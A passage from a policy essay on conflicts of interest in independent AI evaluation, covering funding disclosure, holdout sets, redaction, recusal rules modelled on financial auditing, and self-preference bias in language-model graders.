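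Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems for Epoch did not know that OpenAI was funding the work. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained about this on LessWrong, an online forum. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had told some contributors that an AI company was providing funding, but had not done so systematically and had not named the company. Epoch's agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

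OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train models on them. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch also said it was preparing a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, and promised to tell future contributors more clearly at the outset who was paying and who would have access.

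The holdout set allows a check on whether a model has benefited from seeing the solutions, since its score should then be lower on those 50 problems. The check is fairly weak, however. Suppose a model can really solve 25 per cent of both the 50 holdout problems and the other 250. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 250) ≈ 0.067,

or 6.7 percentage points. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap of up to about 13 points in either direction 19 times out of 20. A model that gained 5 points from the solutions would probably escape notice, even if the two sets were equally difficult.

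If AEF-1 had applied, its duty to disclose conflicts would have required Epoch to mention OpenAI's funding in any report on o3. METR and SecureBio also promise to disclose conflicts in their reports. This helps readers, but it comes too late for a mathematician who would have refused to write problems for OpenAI but has already written them. A better rule would require evaluators to tell contributors about funding and access before they start work. It would also require evaluators to refuse any contract that forbids this, since they may otherwise sign away the right to disclose a conflict before it becomes embarrassing.

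SecureBio's current rules are better at limiting access to the answers. It keeps a holdout set that it shares with nobody outside the organisation, and regularly compares models' scores on it with their scores on the other tasks. It does not share solutions, even for private tests it runs for a builder. It reports only overall scores, so that builders cannot tune a model to particular tasks, and its contracts forbid them to train on any part of the tests.

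### Control over methods and wording

An evaluator with no shares in the builder or job offers from it can still produce a biased report if the builder chooses the tests or edits the text. AEF-1 therefore asks for "analytic autonomy", meaning that the evaluator decides the scope and methods of the evaluation and how to present the results. SecureBio likewise decides its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports. Apollo has a narrower rule, which is to refuse work that would misrepresent its research or results.

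An evaluator who chooses the questions has only part of this control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* shows this with an example that involves no conflict of interest with a builder. In a 2025 exercise run by several countries' AI safety institutes, Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks about fraud and phishing, while the leading institutes ran the models on those tasks and supplied the scoring tools. The automatic scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the last of which was Kenya's responsibility. The paper does not claim that this division of work caused the errors, but it shows that the people best placed to notice them had little control over the scoring.

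SecureBio controls the wording of its public reports, but it does not promise to write one for every evaluation. Without one, readers may have only the builder's summary of its findings. When publication is appropriate, SecureBio issues its own report or statement alongside the builder's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It corrects its reports if it finds errors or changes its mind.

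The letter on embedded assessors asks companies to let evaluators speak to company boards "promptly" and without a filter, which would help when a finding is too sensitive to publish. It also asks companies to let evaluators explain where they disagree with one another or with company staff. These would be useful additions to a contract, because a report's final wording can hide a disagreement without being false.

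Developers still have most of the control over whether an evaluation takes place, so even an evaluator with full control over its methods may have nothing to evaluate. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, treats outside assessments as a supplement to internal testing, for use "where appropriate". Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

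### What the builder may remove

Developers have good reasons to read a report before publication, since it may reveal trade secrets or help somebody misuse a model. SecureBio lets them identify confidential business information for redaction, but does not let them hide a model's performance or unfavourable findings. It tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. SecureBio also withholds dangerous biological details on its own initiative, sometimes after consulting academics, civil society groups or governments.

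The Forum's letter would allow redaction only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests that such grounds can still cover a great deal of material.

METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's report says that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, according to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes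 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is now its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions.

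Both reasons fit the grounds in the Forum's letter, the first under intellectual property and the second under public safety, and both may be correct. But a builder could give the same reasons to hide something embarrassing, and a reader could not tell the difference. A list of permitted grounds would restrain a builder more if someone else applied it, such as a lawyer whom both sides had accepted in advance and who could read the full text.

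METR's right to say what was missing had some value, because without it readers could have mistaken the published evidence for all the evidence. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and METR admits there that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

### The rules side by side

METR and SecureBio each have a conflict-of-interest policy that is longer than the public statements compared here, and Apollo has published only some details of its internal policy. Where the table has a gap for one of these organisations, its full policy may still cover that point.

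| Clause | AEF-1 | METR | Apollo | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties between evaluator and builder | Builder may not control the evaluator | No funding from AI companies, but free access and usage credits | No grants or investments from companies it evaluates, apart from contracts | No control by AI developers |
| Interests of individual staff | Current jobs with the builder or its competitors; direct shares, including close family's | Conflicts in general | "Financial interest", undefined | Potential conflicts in general |
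| Disclosure | Potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | Any conflict it could not remove, in its reports | No public disclosure rule | Funding or its absence, and other potential conflicts |
| Methods and wording | Evaluator decides | Not in the short statement | No work that would misrepresent its results | SecureBio decides, in its own public reports |
| Redaction | Allows protection of sensitive information | Builder could redact non-public information in the 2026 Anthropic assessment; METR could say so | Apollo redacts sensitive information; no rule for builders | Builder may identify business secrets but not hide poor results |
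| Contents of the public report | Methods and results, with a checklist | Company involvement marked in its list of evaluations | Truthful and accurate; new projects start at the highest level of secrecy | Tests, settings, results and the access it had |

SecureBio's published rules are the most detailed on redaction and the handling of test questions, while AEF-1 is the most specific about individual interests. Apollo's rules are the easiest to apply because there are only four. Apollo has not published a promise to disclose conflicts in its reports, though it may well do so in practice.

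### How far published evaluations follow such rules

There is little evidence yet about compliance. The AI Evaluator Forum says that Transluce, METR and SecureBio are early adopters of AEF-1. All three are established evaluation organisations and are probably better at disclosure than most.

The most systematic test of AEF-1 so far is *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, which examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Three researchers separately coded each project from public documents, then settled their disagreements. The standard could be applied to eight of the projects. The other four either had no African researcher in a design or analysis role or ran no models. None of the eight documented all of AEF-1's minimum conditions for its African participants.

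This result is less serious than it sounds because, according to the study, few academic evaluations anywhere would pass, AEF-1 fits some of the projects imperfectly, and projects may have met conditions that their documents don't mention. The reasons for failure are more informative than the count. The two projects that came closest were a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda and a South African project on detecting sentiment in text. Both controlled their own design and resources and fell short for lack of funds. Others depended on free credits from the companies whose models they were testing. One of these, a set of questions in African languages called Uhura, used credits from OpenAI, and several of its authors were affiliated with a model provider.

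METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* shows one kind of dependence by listing 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and marking each as a partnership or as having no company involvement. Twelve are partnerships, and the other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Every listed report on an American company's model was therefore made in partnership with a developer, although METR says it also tests some released models without the developer's help. Readers learn more from this simple label than from a general statement that the evaluator is independent.

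### A low bar, set by the people who have to clear it

Bak-Coleman's main complaint is that evaluators have set themselves a lenient standard. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, compared with about one page for the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, but it omits interests that medical journals have asked about for years. Nearly all of its 39 references concern AI, about a third cite its authors' own work, and it does not engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields. In an earlier essay, Bak-Coleman argued that the Forum's members have substantial ties to the AI industry through wealthy donors, their foundations and staff who move between the two.

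Comparing lengths is a little unfair, since most of AEF-1 covers other subjects, such as access and methods. The complaint about missing questions is much stronger.

Supporters of the standard can reply that it is a minimum, as its title says. The Forum's letter describes it as one example of the terms that evaluations need and says that "far more work will be necessary". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that banning everyone with past connections to a leading developer would be impractical and undesirable, so it is especially important to disclose conflicts and manage them in proportion to their severity. Many of the people who know how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities learned to do it at an AI company.

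The value of former employees is a good argument against excluding them from evaluation teams, but it does not justify leaving recent employment off a checklist. Asking graders about their last four years of employment excludes nobody. If teams include more former employees because they are too valuable to exclude, readers will have more need to know who they are.

The people behind AEF-1 probably knew about stricter rules. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the Forum, and Charles Foster of METR both helped write the standard. A month later, both were co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which calls for a rule that AEF-1 lacks: cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction. This doesn't prove that either of them wanted the rule in AEF-1, because the paper has dozens of authors and warns that they do not all endorse every claim.

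*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that standards such as AEF-1 have mostly come from organisations that already have the resources to meet them, and may rest on assumptions that do not hold for poorer evaluators. Both criticisms can be right, because they concern different clauses. AEF-1 requires computing power and access that a small university group may be unable to get, but it requires too little disclosure of job offers, which any evaluator could disclose for free. A revision could tighten the rules on conflicts without adding to the burden on small evaluators.

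Even a much better checklist would not resolve one of Bak-Coleman's objections, which is that an evaluator whose staff have no shares, former employers or job offers in the industry may still soften a report because it wants to test the builder's next model. The whole organisation has this interest, so replacing one grader with another does not remove it, and readers learn little from its disclosure because nearly every evaluator has it. To address this, the Forum's letter asks builders to protect evaluators from retaliation and calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Builders and funders would have to make those promises, since an evaluator cannot guarantee its own future access by writing a stricter charter.

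## When an evaluator must step aside

If only one grader has a conflict of interest, the evaluator can usually reassign the work. A charter must say which interests require recusal. A list that is too narrow can let a grader with a large stake stay on the evaluation, but one that is too broad may exclude everyone who knows how to do the work.

### Shares and funds

Share ownership is the easiest trigger to define. Kalkar and colleagues write that AEF-1 requires graders to step aside if they or an immediate family member holds direct equity in the company under evaluation. They mention no minimum holding, so a single share would be enough.

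Apollo Research recuses people from an evaluation if they have a "financial interest" in the company whose AI is being evaluated. It does not define the phrase, which could cover share options, an unpaid bonus or consulting fee, or even a pension fund that owns a few of the company's shares.

Brundage and colleagues are more lenient. They would forbid direct holdings only for the lead auditor and let others on the team keep their shares if they disclose them. They argue that many experts own shares in AI companies, so a complete ban could leave too few auditors. But seniority is a poor guide to influence over an evaluation, because a junior grader who elicits the model's abilities can lower a score before the lead auditor sees it. It would be safer to apply the ban to everyone who designs tests, elicits abilities, settles doubtful cases or signs the report.

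Index funds need separate treatment because so many people own them. A grader with $200,000 in a fund that keeps 2 per cent of its money in the developer has an indirect stake of $4,000. If a failed evaluation lowered the developer's share price by 2 per cent, this grader would lose $80, while the grader in the earlier example, who has $3 million in shares, would lose $60,000. A fund that held only AI companies might have 20 per cent of its money in the developer, in which case the grader would lose $800.

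The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a more precise version of these rules for financial auditors, 17 CFR 210.2-01. An accounting firm isn't independent if anyone on the audit team, or a spouse or dependant of theirs, has any direct investment in the client, including shares, bonds and options. The ban also covers the team's superiors and the other partners in the lead partner's office. Indirect investments disqualify the firm only if they are material, and a holding in a diversified fund doesn't count as long as the person owns no more than 5 per cent of the fund.

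AI evaluators could copy most of this. Covering the wider circle of people is especially useful, since a manager who owns shares can pressure a grader who owns none. Evaluators would probably want to add a limit for funds that concentrate on AI. They should also apply the trigger to shares in the developer's direct competitors.

### Past work, recent jobs and new offers

Someone who helped build a model shouldn't grade it, however long ago they left the company. Similarly, the SEC rule lets people who leave a client join its auditor, but they may not take part in or influence an audit of any period in which they worked for the client. This restriction doesn't expire, because it depends on which period is being audited.

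This is harder to apply to AI because developers reuse so much from one model to the next. An engineer who wrote part of the training data for one model may find the same data in its successor two years later. A charter could extend the ban to any later model that uses the part the engineer built.

Recent employment is a different problem. A grader who left the developer six months ago may never have worked on the model, but still has friends there and may want to go back. A cooling-off period addresses this by requiring a fixed time to pass before the grader can evaluate the developer's models. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods but don't set a length. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests a cooling-off period for evaluators who want to join the developer they assessed or one of its competitors, so that they have less reason to soften a report in the hope of a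 job.

The SEC's fixed cooling-off period covers this second kind of move. If a member of the audit team takes a job overseeing the client's financial reporting before roughly a full annual audit has passed, the accounting firm is no longer independent and can't audit that client. This gives the firm a strong reason to keep track of where its staff go. An AI evaluator could start with a year in both directions, although there is no good evidence that one year is better than two.

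None of the evaluators' published rules sets a threshold for job offers, but the professional code of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, does. An auditor who is considering a job with a client, or has received an offer from it, must promptly tell their own firm and leave the audit until they have rejected the offer or stopped seeking the job. Under this rule, the METR team member who was in talks with Anthropic would have had to leave the assessment while the talks continued. It makes sense to apply the rule once talks begin, because candidates have the most reason to please an employer before it has decided whether to hire them.

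If graders must step aside when a developer offers them a job, a developer could use an offer to remove a grader it fears. The rule should therefore let graders continue if they refuse the offer immediately and report it.

Personal ties are the hardest to put into a rule. The SEC's specific test covers spouses, dependants, parents, children and siblings who have accounting or financial oversight jobs at the client. The equivalent for AI would be a close relative who worked on the model or whose pay depends on its success. Friendships can matter just as much, but a ban on evaluators with friends at the developer would exclude much of the field. The SEC handles such cases with a general test, under which an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. An evaluation team's charter could apply the same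 test with a reasonable reader of the report in place of the investor, provided that someone other than the grader decides.

### A recusal from start to finish

Suppose a grader is testing whether a model can break into computers. Two weeks in, her husband accepts a job with the model's developer that includes shares.

An evaluator with a conflict first has to declare it to whoever handles conflicts. Many conflicts should come to light before an evaluation starts. For example, before accepting a client and every year afterward, American audit firms must describe in writing any relationships that may reasonably bear on their independence, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Circumstances change, so evaluators should also be required to report anything new at once.

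The threshold for declaring an interest should be much lower than the threshold for stepping aside. UK Biobank (2025), which supplies health data to medical researchers, requires the people covered by its conflicts policy to declare any shareholding, "however small". They must also declare grants received from UK Biobank's funders in the previous two years. Declaring an interest that seems trivial takes a few minutes and lets someone else decide whether it is trivial.

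Someone outside the project then rules on the conflict. In this case the ruling should take only a few minutes, because a spouse's shares are on the list of automatic triggers. The project leader shouldn't decide, because losing a grader halfway through would be inconvenient for them.

A grader with a conflict must then stay out of the evaluation. Stanford University's *APB Conflict of Interest Guidelines* (2024) set this rule for a panel that reviews the safety of biological research. A member with a conflict must leave the room for both the discussion and the vote. The member may stay for the presentation if colleagues need information about the project, but must leave before the discussion begins.

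Leaving the room would not be enough in an AI evaluation, because the team makes most of the important choices over several weeks, in code and messages, and may never hold a formal vote. The team should remove the conflicted grader's access to the test questions, results, scoring tools, drafts and project chat. If the team still needs her knowledge, she can answer written questions that go into the file. This would also work well for a former employee who knows the model too well to grade it.

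The recused evaluator's two weeks of work may still be biased, so her replacement should recheck the cases where she had to use her judgment and repeat some of her attempts to draw out the model's abilities. She should have no say in who replaces her. The replacement also needs comparable skills, or the recusal may make the evaluation worse in order to avoid a bias that was only possible.

At Stanford, staff record each recusal in the minutes. An AI evaluation team should record the reason, the date of the declaration, the date the grader's access ended and the work the grader had already done. The public report needs less detail. It could say that one grader left after two weeks because a family member had acquired shares in the developer, and that a colleague had rechecked her work. Readers don't need her name or the value of the shares to judge whether the team handled the conflict properly.

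### A team of twelve

An invented example shows how these rules affect a small organisation. An evaluator has twelve graders, and four of them hold shares in the developer. Three left the developer within the past year, and exactly one of those three also holds shares. One of the twelve is an engineer who helped build the model.

The shareholders and recent leavers total 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 people. Six graders remain if the engineer is one of them, and five if the engineer is a seventh person, perhaps one who left two years ago after working on the training data.

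The number also depends on which triggers the charter contains. In the second column of the table, the engineer is neither a shareholder nor a recent leaver. In the third, the engineer is one of the two recent leavers who hold no shares.

| Grounds for recusal | Graders left if the engineer is a separate person | Graders left if the engineer is a recent leaver |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 8 | 8 |
| Shares or work on the model | 7 | 7 |
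| Shares, work on the model or a job there in the past year | 5 | 6 |

Now suppose that the evaluation needs six qualified people. With six left, it can go ahead, but there is nobody in reserve. If each of them has a 5 per cent chance of falling ill or becoming unavailable for some other reason, and these chances are independent, the probability that all six can finish is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74.

The evaluator would therefore have about a one in four chance of ending up short of staff. It would also have a problem if the six lacked a skill it needed. For example, if the only two graders who understand laboratory work with viruses both own shares, ten other graders can't replace them.

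With five left, the evaluator is one person short. It could bring in a grader from elsewhere. Kalkar and colleagues would allow evaluators to form a consortium or hire specialist subcontractors, as long as one lead organisation remains accountable. The evaluator could also reduce the scope of the evaluation and state clearly what it did not test. The worst response would be to secretly waive a trigger for whichever colleague is most useful. If the evaluator can neither fill the place nor usefully reduce the scope, it shouldn't issue a grade.

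### The objection from scarce expertise

The main objection to strict recusal rules is that they would often produce this outcome, because so many of the experts have worked for a developer or own shares in one.

Other restrictions may further reduce the pool of evaluators. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic, OpenAI and outside evaluators have discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The restriction is meant mainly to protect trade secrets rather than prevent bias, but it would still limit how much work the field's few qualified people could do.

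The objection is much weaker for shares than for experience. A grader who sells their shares still knows as much about testing models, but when a charter excludes a grader because of an old job, the team loses that grader's knowledge. Charters can therefore be strict about shares and more flexible about past employment.

In the example, three of the four shareholders are not recent leavers. If the engineer is a separate person and one of these three sells, the team is back to six. If all three sell, it has eight. Divestment is therefore the most effective remedy here, but the grader may have to pay tax and will miss any later rise in the share price. Brundage and colleagues point out that former employees of private AI companies may be unable to sell at short notice. An evaluator may have to help with the cost, or ask people to start selling when they join instead of when an evaluation begins.

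Under the SEC rule, when a firm takes on a new client, its staff must dispose of forbidden investments before the firm signs the engagement letter or starts the audit, whichever comes first. Someone who inherits shares in an existing client has up to 30 days to dispose of them, starting when they know about the shares and have the right to sell them. That would be too long for a three-week AI evaluation, so a grader in that position should stay off the work until the sale is complete.

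An expert with a conflict of interest can stay on an evaluation if they disclose the conflict and a second reviewer checks their work. This makes sense when the expert has a rare skill and the conflict is moderate, such as having worked for the developer 18 months ago. The drawback is mostly the extra time. If the expert's work took 200 hours, repeating a quarter of it would take about 50, and the reviewer has to come from the same small pool of experts. A reviewer who sees only the finished work will also miss the tests the expert decided not to run, so the reviewer should approve the plan before testing starts, which takes more time.

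A cooling-off period has a bigger drawback in AI than in accounting because knowledge goes out of date so quickly. A year after leaving a developer, a former employee may know little about its latest models but still have most of the same friends there, so the wait may reduce their expertise more than their bias. It also makes recruitment harder, because someone who would have to wait a year before joining a developer may decide not to become an evaluator.

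Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise for recent leavers, who could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task but not lead the audit. In the example, this could apply to either of the two recent leavers who have no shares, provided they didn't build the model. They acknowledge that a lead auditor could lead in name only while the subcontractor did the real work. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives lead auditors a reason to check the work, although it won't help much if they lack the skill to do so.

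Brundage and colleagues also recommend public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. A register makes it riskier for graders to leave something out, because former colleagues and journalists can compare the entries with what they know, but it doesn't free any graders for the team of twelve. Somebody also has to keep the register up to date, and graders lose some privacy. Publishing that a grader has a holding, but not its value, would limit that loss. People who test for dangerous abilities may also have security reasons for keeping some details private.

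Rotation deals with a conflict that develops during the work. An evaluator who spends months inside a developer's office gets to know the staff and may start to see problems as they do. The SEC requires an audit's lead partner to step down after five years and stay away from that client for another five. AI evaluators would probably need a much shorter period, but each change requires someone new to learn the developer's systems. The team of twelve could hardly rotate, since the charter leaves it with no spare graders. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that an evaluator in this position should have its staff outside the developer review the findings periodically.

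When an evaluator departs from the usual safeguards because experts are scarce, Brundage and colleagues say it should justify the departure and disclose it prominently. This seems right, because readers can then discount the result. Disclosure also creates a record of how often scarcity is the reason, which would show whether the field needs to train more people.

### When the whole organisation must abstain

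Recusing individuals cannot help if the organisation itself has the conflict. An evaluator that the developer owns or controls would have to abstain under AEF-1, since changing its staff would not make it independent. The same should apply if the evaluator's pay depends on the result. If the evaluator's director owns shares in the developer, the director's recusal may be enough, but only if they give up control over the budget, the report and the graders' careers for that evaluation.

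An organisation also has a conflict if it helped to make what it is now supposed to evaluate. The SEC rule bars auditors from selling an audit client ten kinds of service, with some exceptions:

- bookkeeping
- designing or installing financial information systems
- valuations
- actuarial work
- taking over the client's internal audit
- management functions
- recruitment and other personnel services
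- broking, investment advice and investment banking
- legal services
- expert services unrelated to the audit, such as supporting the client's side in a lawsuit

Several of these would leave auditors checking their own work, and others would have them act as the client's manager or advocate. An AI evaluator would be in a similar position if it had designed the safeguards it was testing or written training data for the model. Even under the ban Kalkar and colleagues propose on selling advice or repairs, an evaluator would need to explain how it broke a safeguard, since this is part of reporting the fault. The conflict arises when the developer pays the evaluator to build a better safeguard and then asks it to test that safeguard.

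The terms of a contract can also make an impartial grade impossible. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and decide what to publish. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while the two sides established a working relationship. A firm that accepts these approval terms may still find serious faults and help Anthropic fix them, but it shouldn't present the result as an independent grade, because readers cannot know what Anthropic would have refused to approve.

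Evaluators shouldn't step aside merely because they hope to test the developer's next model, since a rule that strict would leave almost nobody to evaluate models.

An organisation that abstains should publish a short notice in place of the grade. In it, the organisation should identify the model and version, name who asked for the evaluation, describe the conflict, give the dates, and state whether any testing took place and that it has reached no conclusion about the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that merely stating that a review happened can give readers a false sense of security, because they may infer that the developer's practices are adequate.

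The notice should also say that the reason was a conflict of interest, since evaluators can withhold a finding for other reasons. SecureBio says in its public reports when it had too little access to assess some aspect of a model, and it may decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use of its tests are inadequate. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists for answering a question. Another evaluator might also lack access or a reliable method, but if the only obstacle is a conflict of interest, a different evaluator could do the work straight away.

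An evaluator could hide a result that embarrasses the developer by declaring a conflict of interest and publishing nothing. To prevent this, it should check for organisational conflicts before it sees any scores. If one emerges later, it should give its complete records to another evaluator, who can decide which results to trust and which tests to repeat. The contract has to permit this transfer from the start, because the developer may not agree to it once the results look bad. The evaluator should immediately report any sign of serious danger to the developer's safety staff and board, even if a conflict prevents it from issuing a grade.

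## When the grader is an AI model from the same developer

The grader who should be recused may also be an AI model. Many tests ask for a summary or a paragraph of advice, which a program can't check against an answer key, and people are too slow and expensive to read thousands of them. Evaluators therefore often use a language model to grade the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States and the European Union. Its guidance, *Best Practice*, calls such automated evaluations increasingly central to how organisations compare AI systems.

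The evaluator sends the grading model the question, the answer and a rubric, which is a list of criteria with instructions for scoring. The model replies with a score, and a program adds up the scores. The grading model may also pick the better of two answers or rank a longer list.

A developer has good reasons to use its own model as the grader, since it knows the model well and confidential material stays inside the company. The grader also has no financial or career stake in the result. But it has probably learned from much the same data as the model it is grading, and the same company decided what a good answer looks like for both, so it may reward habits that the two share. It is debatable whether this is an "interest", but the risk to the result is much the same as when a person marks a close colleague's work. The developer also has an ordinary conflict of interest, because it chooses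 the grader, writes its instructions and gains from a good mark.

A grading model's bias is easier to measure than a person's, because researchers can have the model grade thousands of answers and compare its marks with those of other graders.

### Telling favouritism from good judgment

Researchers have studied AI models' tendency to favor their own answers since at least 2023. Zheng and colleagues called it self-enhancement bias that year, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Some early studies only compared the scores a model gave itself with those it gave other models, which can make a model look biased when its answers are actually better.

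Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the grader. They took two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. All eight models answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked the eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. The bias for each answer is

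average place from the other seven graders − place from its own model.

If the other graders rank an answer fifth on average and a model from the same developer as the one that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is three places. The quality of the answer cancels out because all the graders are ranking the same text.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Qwen model put its own answer ahead in only 19 per cent of comparisons, so a simple count of wins would have missed its bias. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 put its own answer ahead in 99.4 per cent, but its bias was only 0.97 places because the other graders also rated its answers best. In a second experiment with 200 simulated doctor-patient consultations, the average bias was smaller, between 0.5 and 0.6 places.

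Raw scores can give a different impression from rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other graders did on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. It probably graded all the models' answers harshly, but its own a little less so.

This method can't rule out that a model is right about its own answer and the other seven are wrong. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when Ansari and colleagues published their results. Human scores were available to Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, who had nine older models answer 596 prompts and then grade one another. Three trained people also scored each answer. Leaving out some adjustments, the researchers' equation was

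grader's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if it comes from a sibling model).

Here β measures how closely the grader follows the human scores, and γ and λ measure favouritism. In one of their illustrations, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and leniency is zero. An answer that people score at 0.5 then gets 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the grader wrote it.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs when grading, two older Claude models hardly did, and the small Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. The biases were small, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, so a bias of about 0.02 could decide whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher.

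### Favouring the rest of the family

A developer could stop a model from grading itself and use another model from the same family instead. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The graders made 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers, and no model graded its own. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's grader than from the other three.

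The researchers also compared each grader's support for its own family with its support for other families. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi almost impartial, mainly because Qwen had written the best answers and Yi the worst. When they accounted for human preferences on a subset of the answers, the family effect hardly changed.

Familiar wording may explain part of the family effect. On average, each word or word fragment was about twice as predictable to the grader in an answer from another model in the same family as in one from a model outside it. The estimated family effect fell by 61 per cent when the researchers controlled for predictability, though they warn that this doesn't prove predictability causes the effect.

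Ansari and colleagues found that graders placed their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than graders from other families did. They caution that this average can't show whether siblings favour each other, because it includes each model's ranking of its own answer. A rough calculation suggests that they do. Let *a* be a model's average preference for its own answer and *b* its preference for its sibling's, both measured against the six graders from other families. The two published averages then give

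a − b/7 = 1.22 and (a + b)/2 = 1.27,

so *a* is about 1.4 places and *b* about 1.2. If siblings had been impartial, the family average would have been only about 0.6.

The effect isn't universal. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found family bias in the Claude and GPT models but not in Llama or Mistral. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of graders that handle images as well as text, found it in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Qwen model graded its own family 2.78 percentage points more harshly than the other graders did. A charter should still assume by default that sibling models are biased, because a developer that wants an exception can test a particular grader and publish the result.

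### What abstention does to a ranking

Under an abstention rule, a model doesn't grade answers from its own developer's models. The medical experiment gives a rough idea of the effect, although its published figures only let us remove each model's ranking of itself. That ranking makes up one eighth of the model's average, so removing it increases the model's mean place (lower is better) by one eighth of its bias. Sol's mean place would go from 4.30 to about 4.67 (4.30 + 2.94/8).

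| Model | Mean place, all eight graders | Bias of its own grader | Mean place without its own grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 3.65 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 4.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | 4.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | 4.71 |

Sol drops from fourth to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5, and the two Qwen models stay at the bottom. The results are approximate, but the gap between Sol and Sonnet is too large for rounding to change their order. Without the doctors' review, nobody can tell whether the new ranking is more accurate.

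Sol loses a place because its grader was more biased than Sonnet's. If all eight graders had been equally biased, every mean would have risen by the same amount, without changing the ranking. A smaller developer with no grader on the panel would still have been at a disadvantage, because its model would not have received that increase.

Abstention can also introduce a new error, because it gives each model a different set of graders. The International Network's guidance advises evaluators to use the same graders for every model they compare. Suppose developers A, B and C each supply one model and one grader, and the three models are equally good. The graders from B and C give every answer 70, while A's is lenient and gives 76. A's model, marked only by B and C, averages 70, while B's model, marked by A and C, averages 73. A's model scores three points lower because the lenient grader abstains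 from marking it.

An evaluator can avoid this in two ways. It can measure each grader's leniency on answers from developers outside the comparison and subtract that from the grader's scores. Or it can use only graders from those outside developers, which is simpler but excludes most of the best models when every leading company has a model in the comparison.

### How much a panel helps

Even without abstention, a panel limits the influence of one biased grader. Sol gives itself an average place of about 1.7, while the other seven graders give it about 4.7. Sol's bias would shift its average by 2.94 places if it were the only grader, but shifts it by only 0.37 on the panel of eight.

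The panel's make-up matters as well as its size. Awuni and colleagues compared other panels with a balanced one that drew equally on all four model families. When one grader shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5 per cent of the results changed. An all-Qwen panel differed from the balanced panel in 22.1 per cent of comparisons, and an all-Gemma panel in 58.3 per cent.

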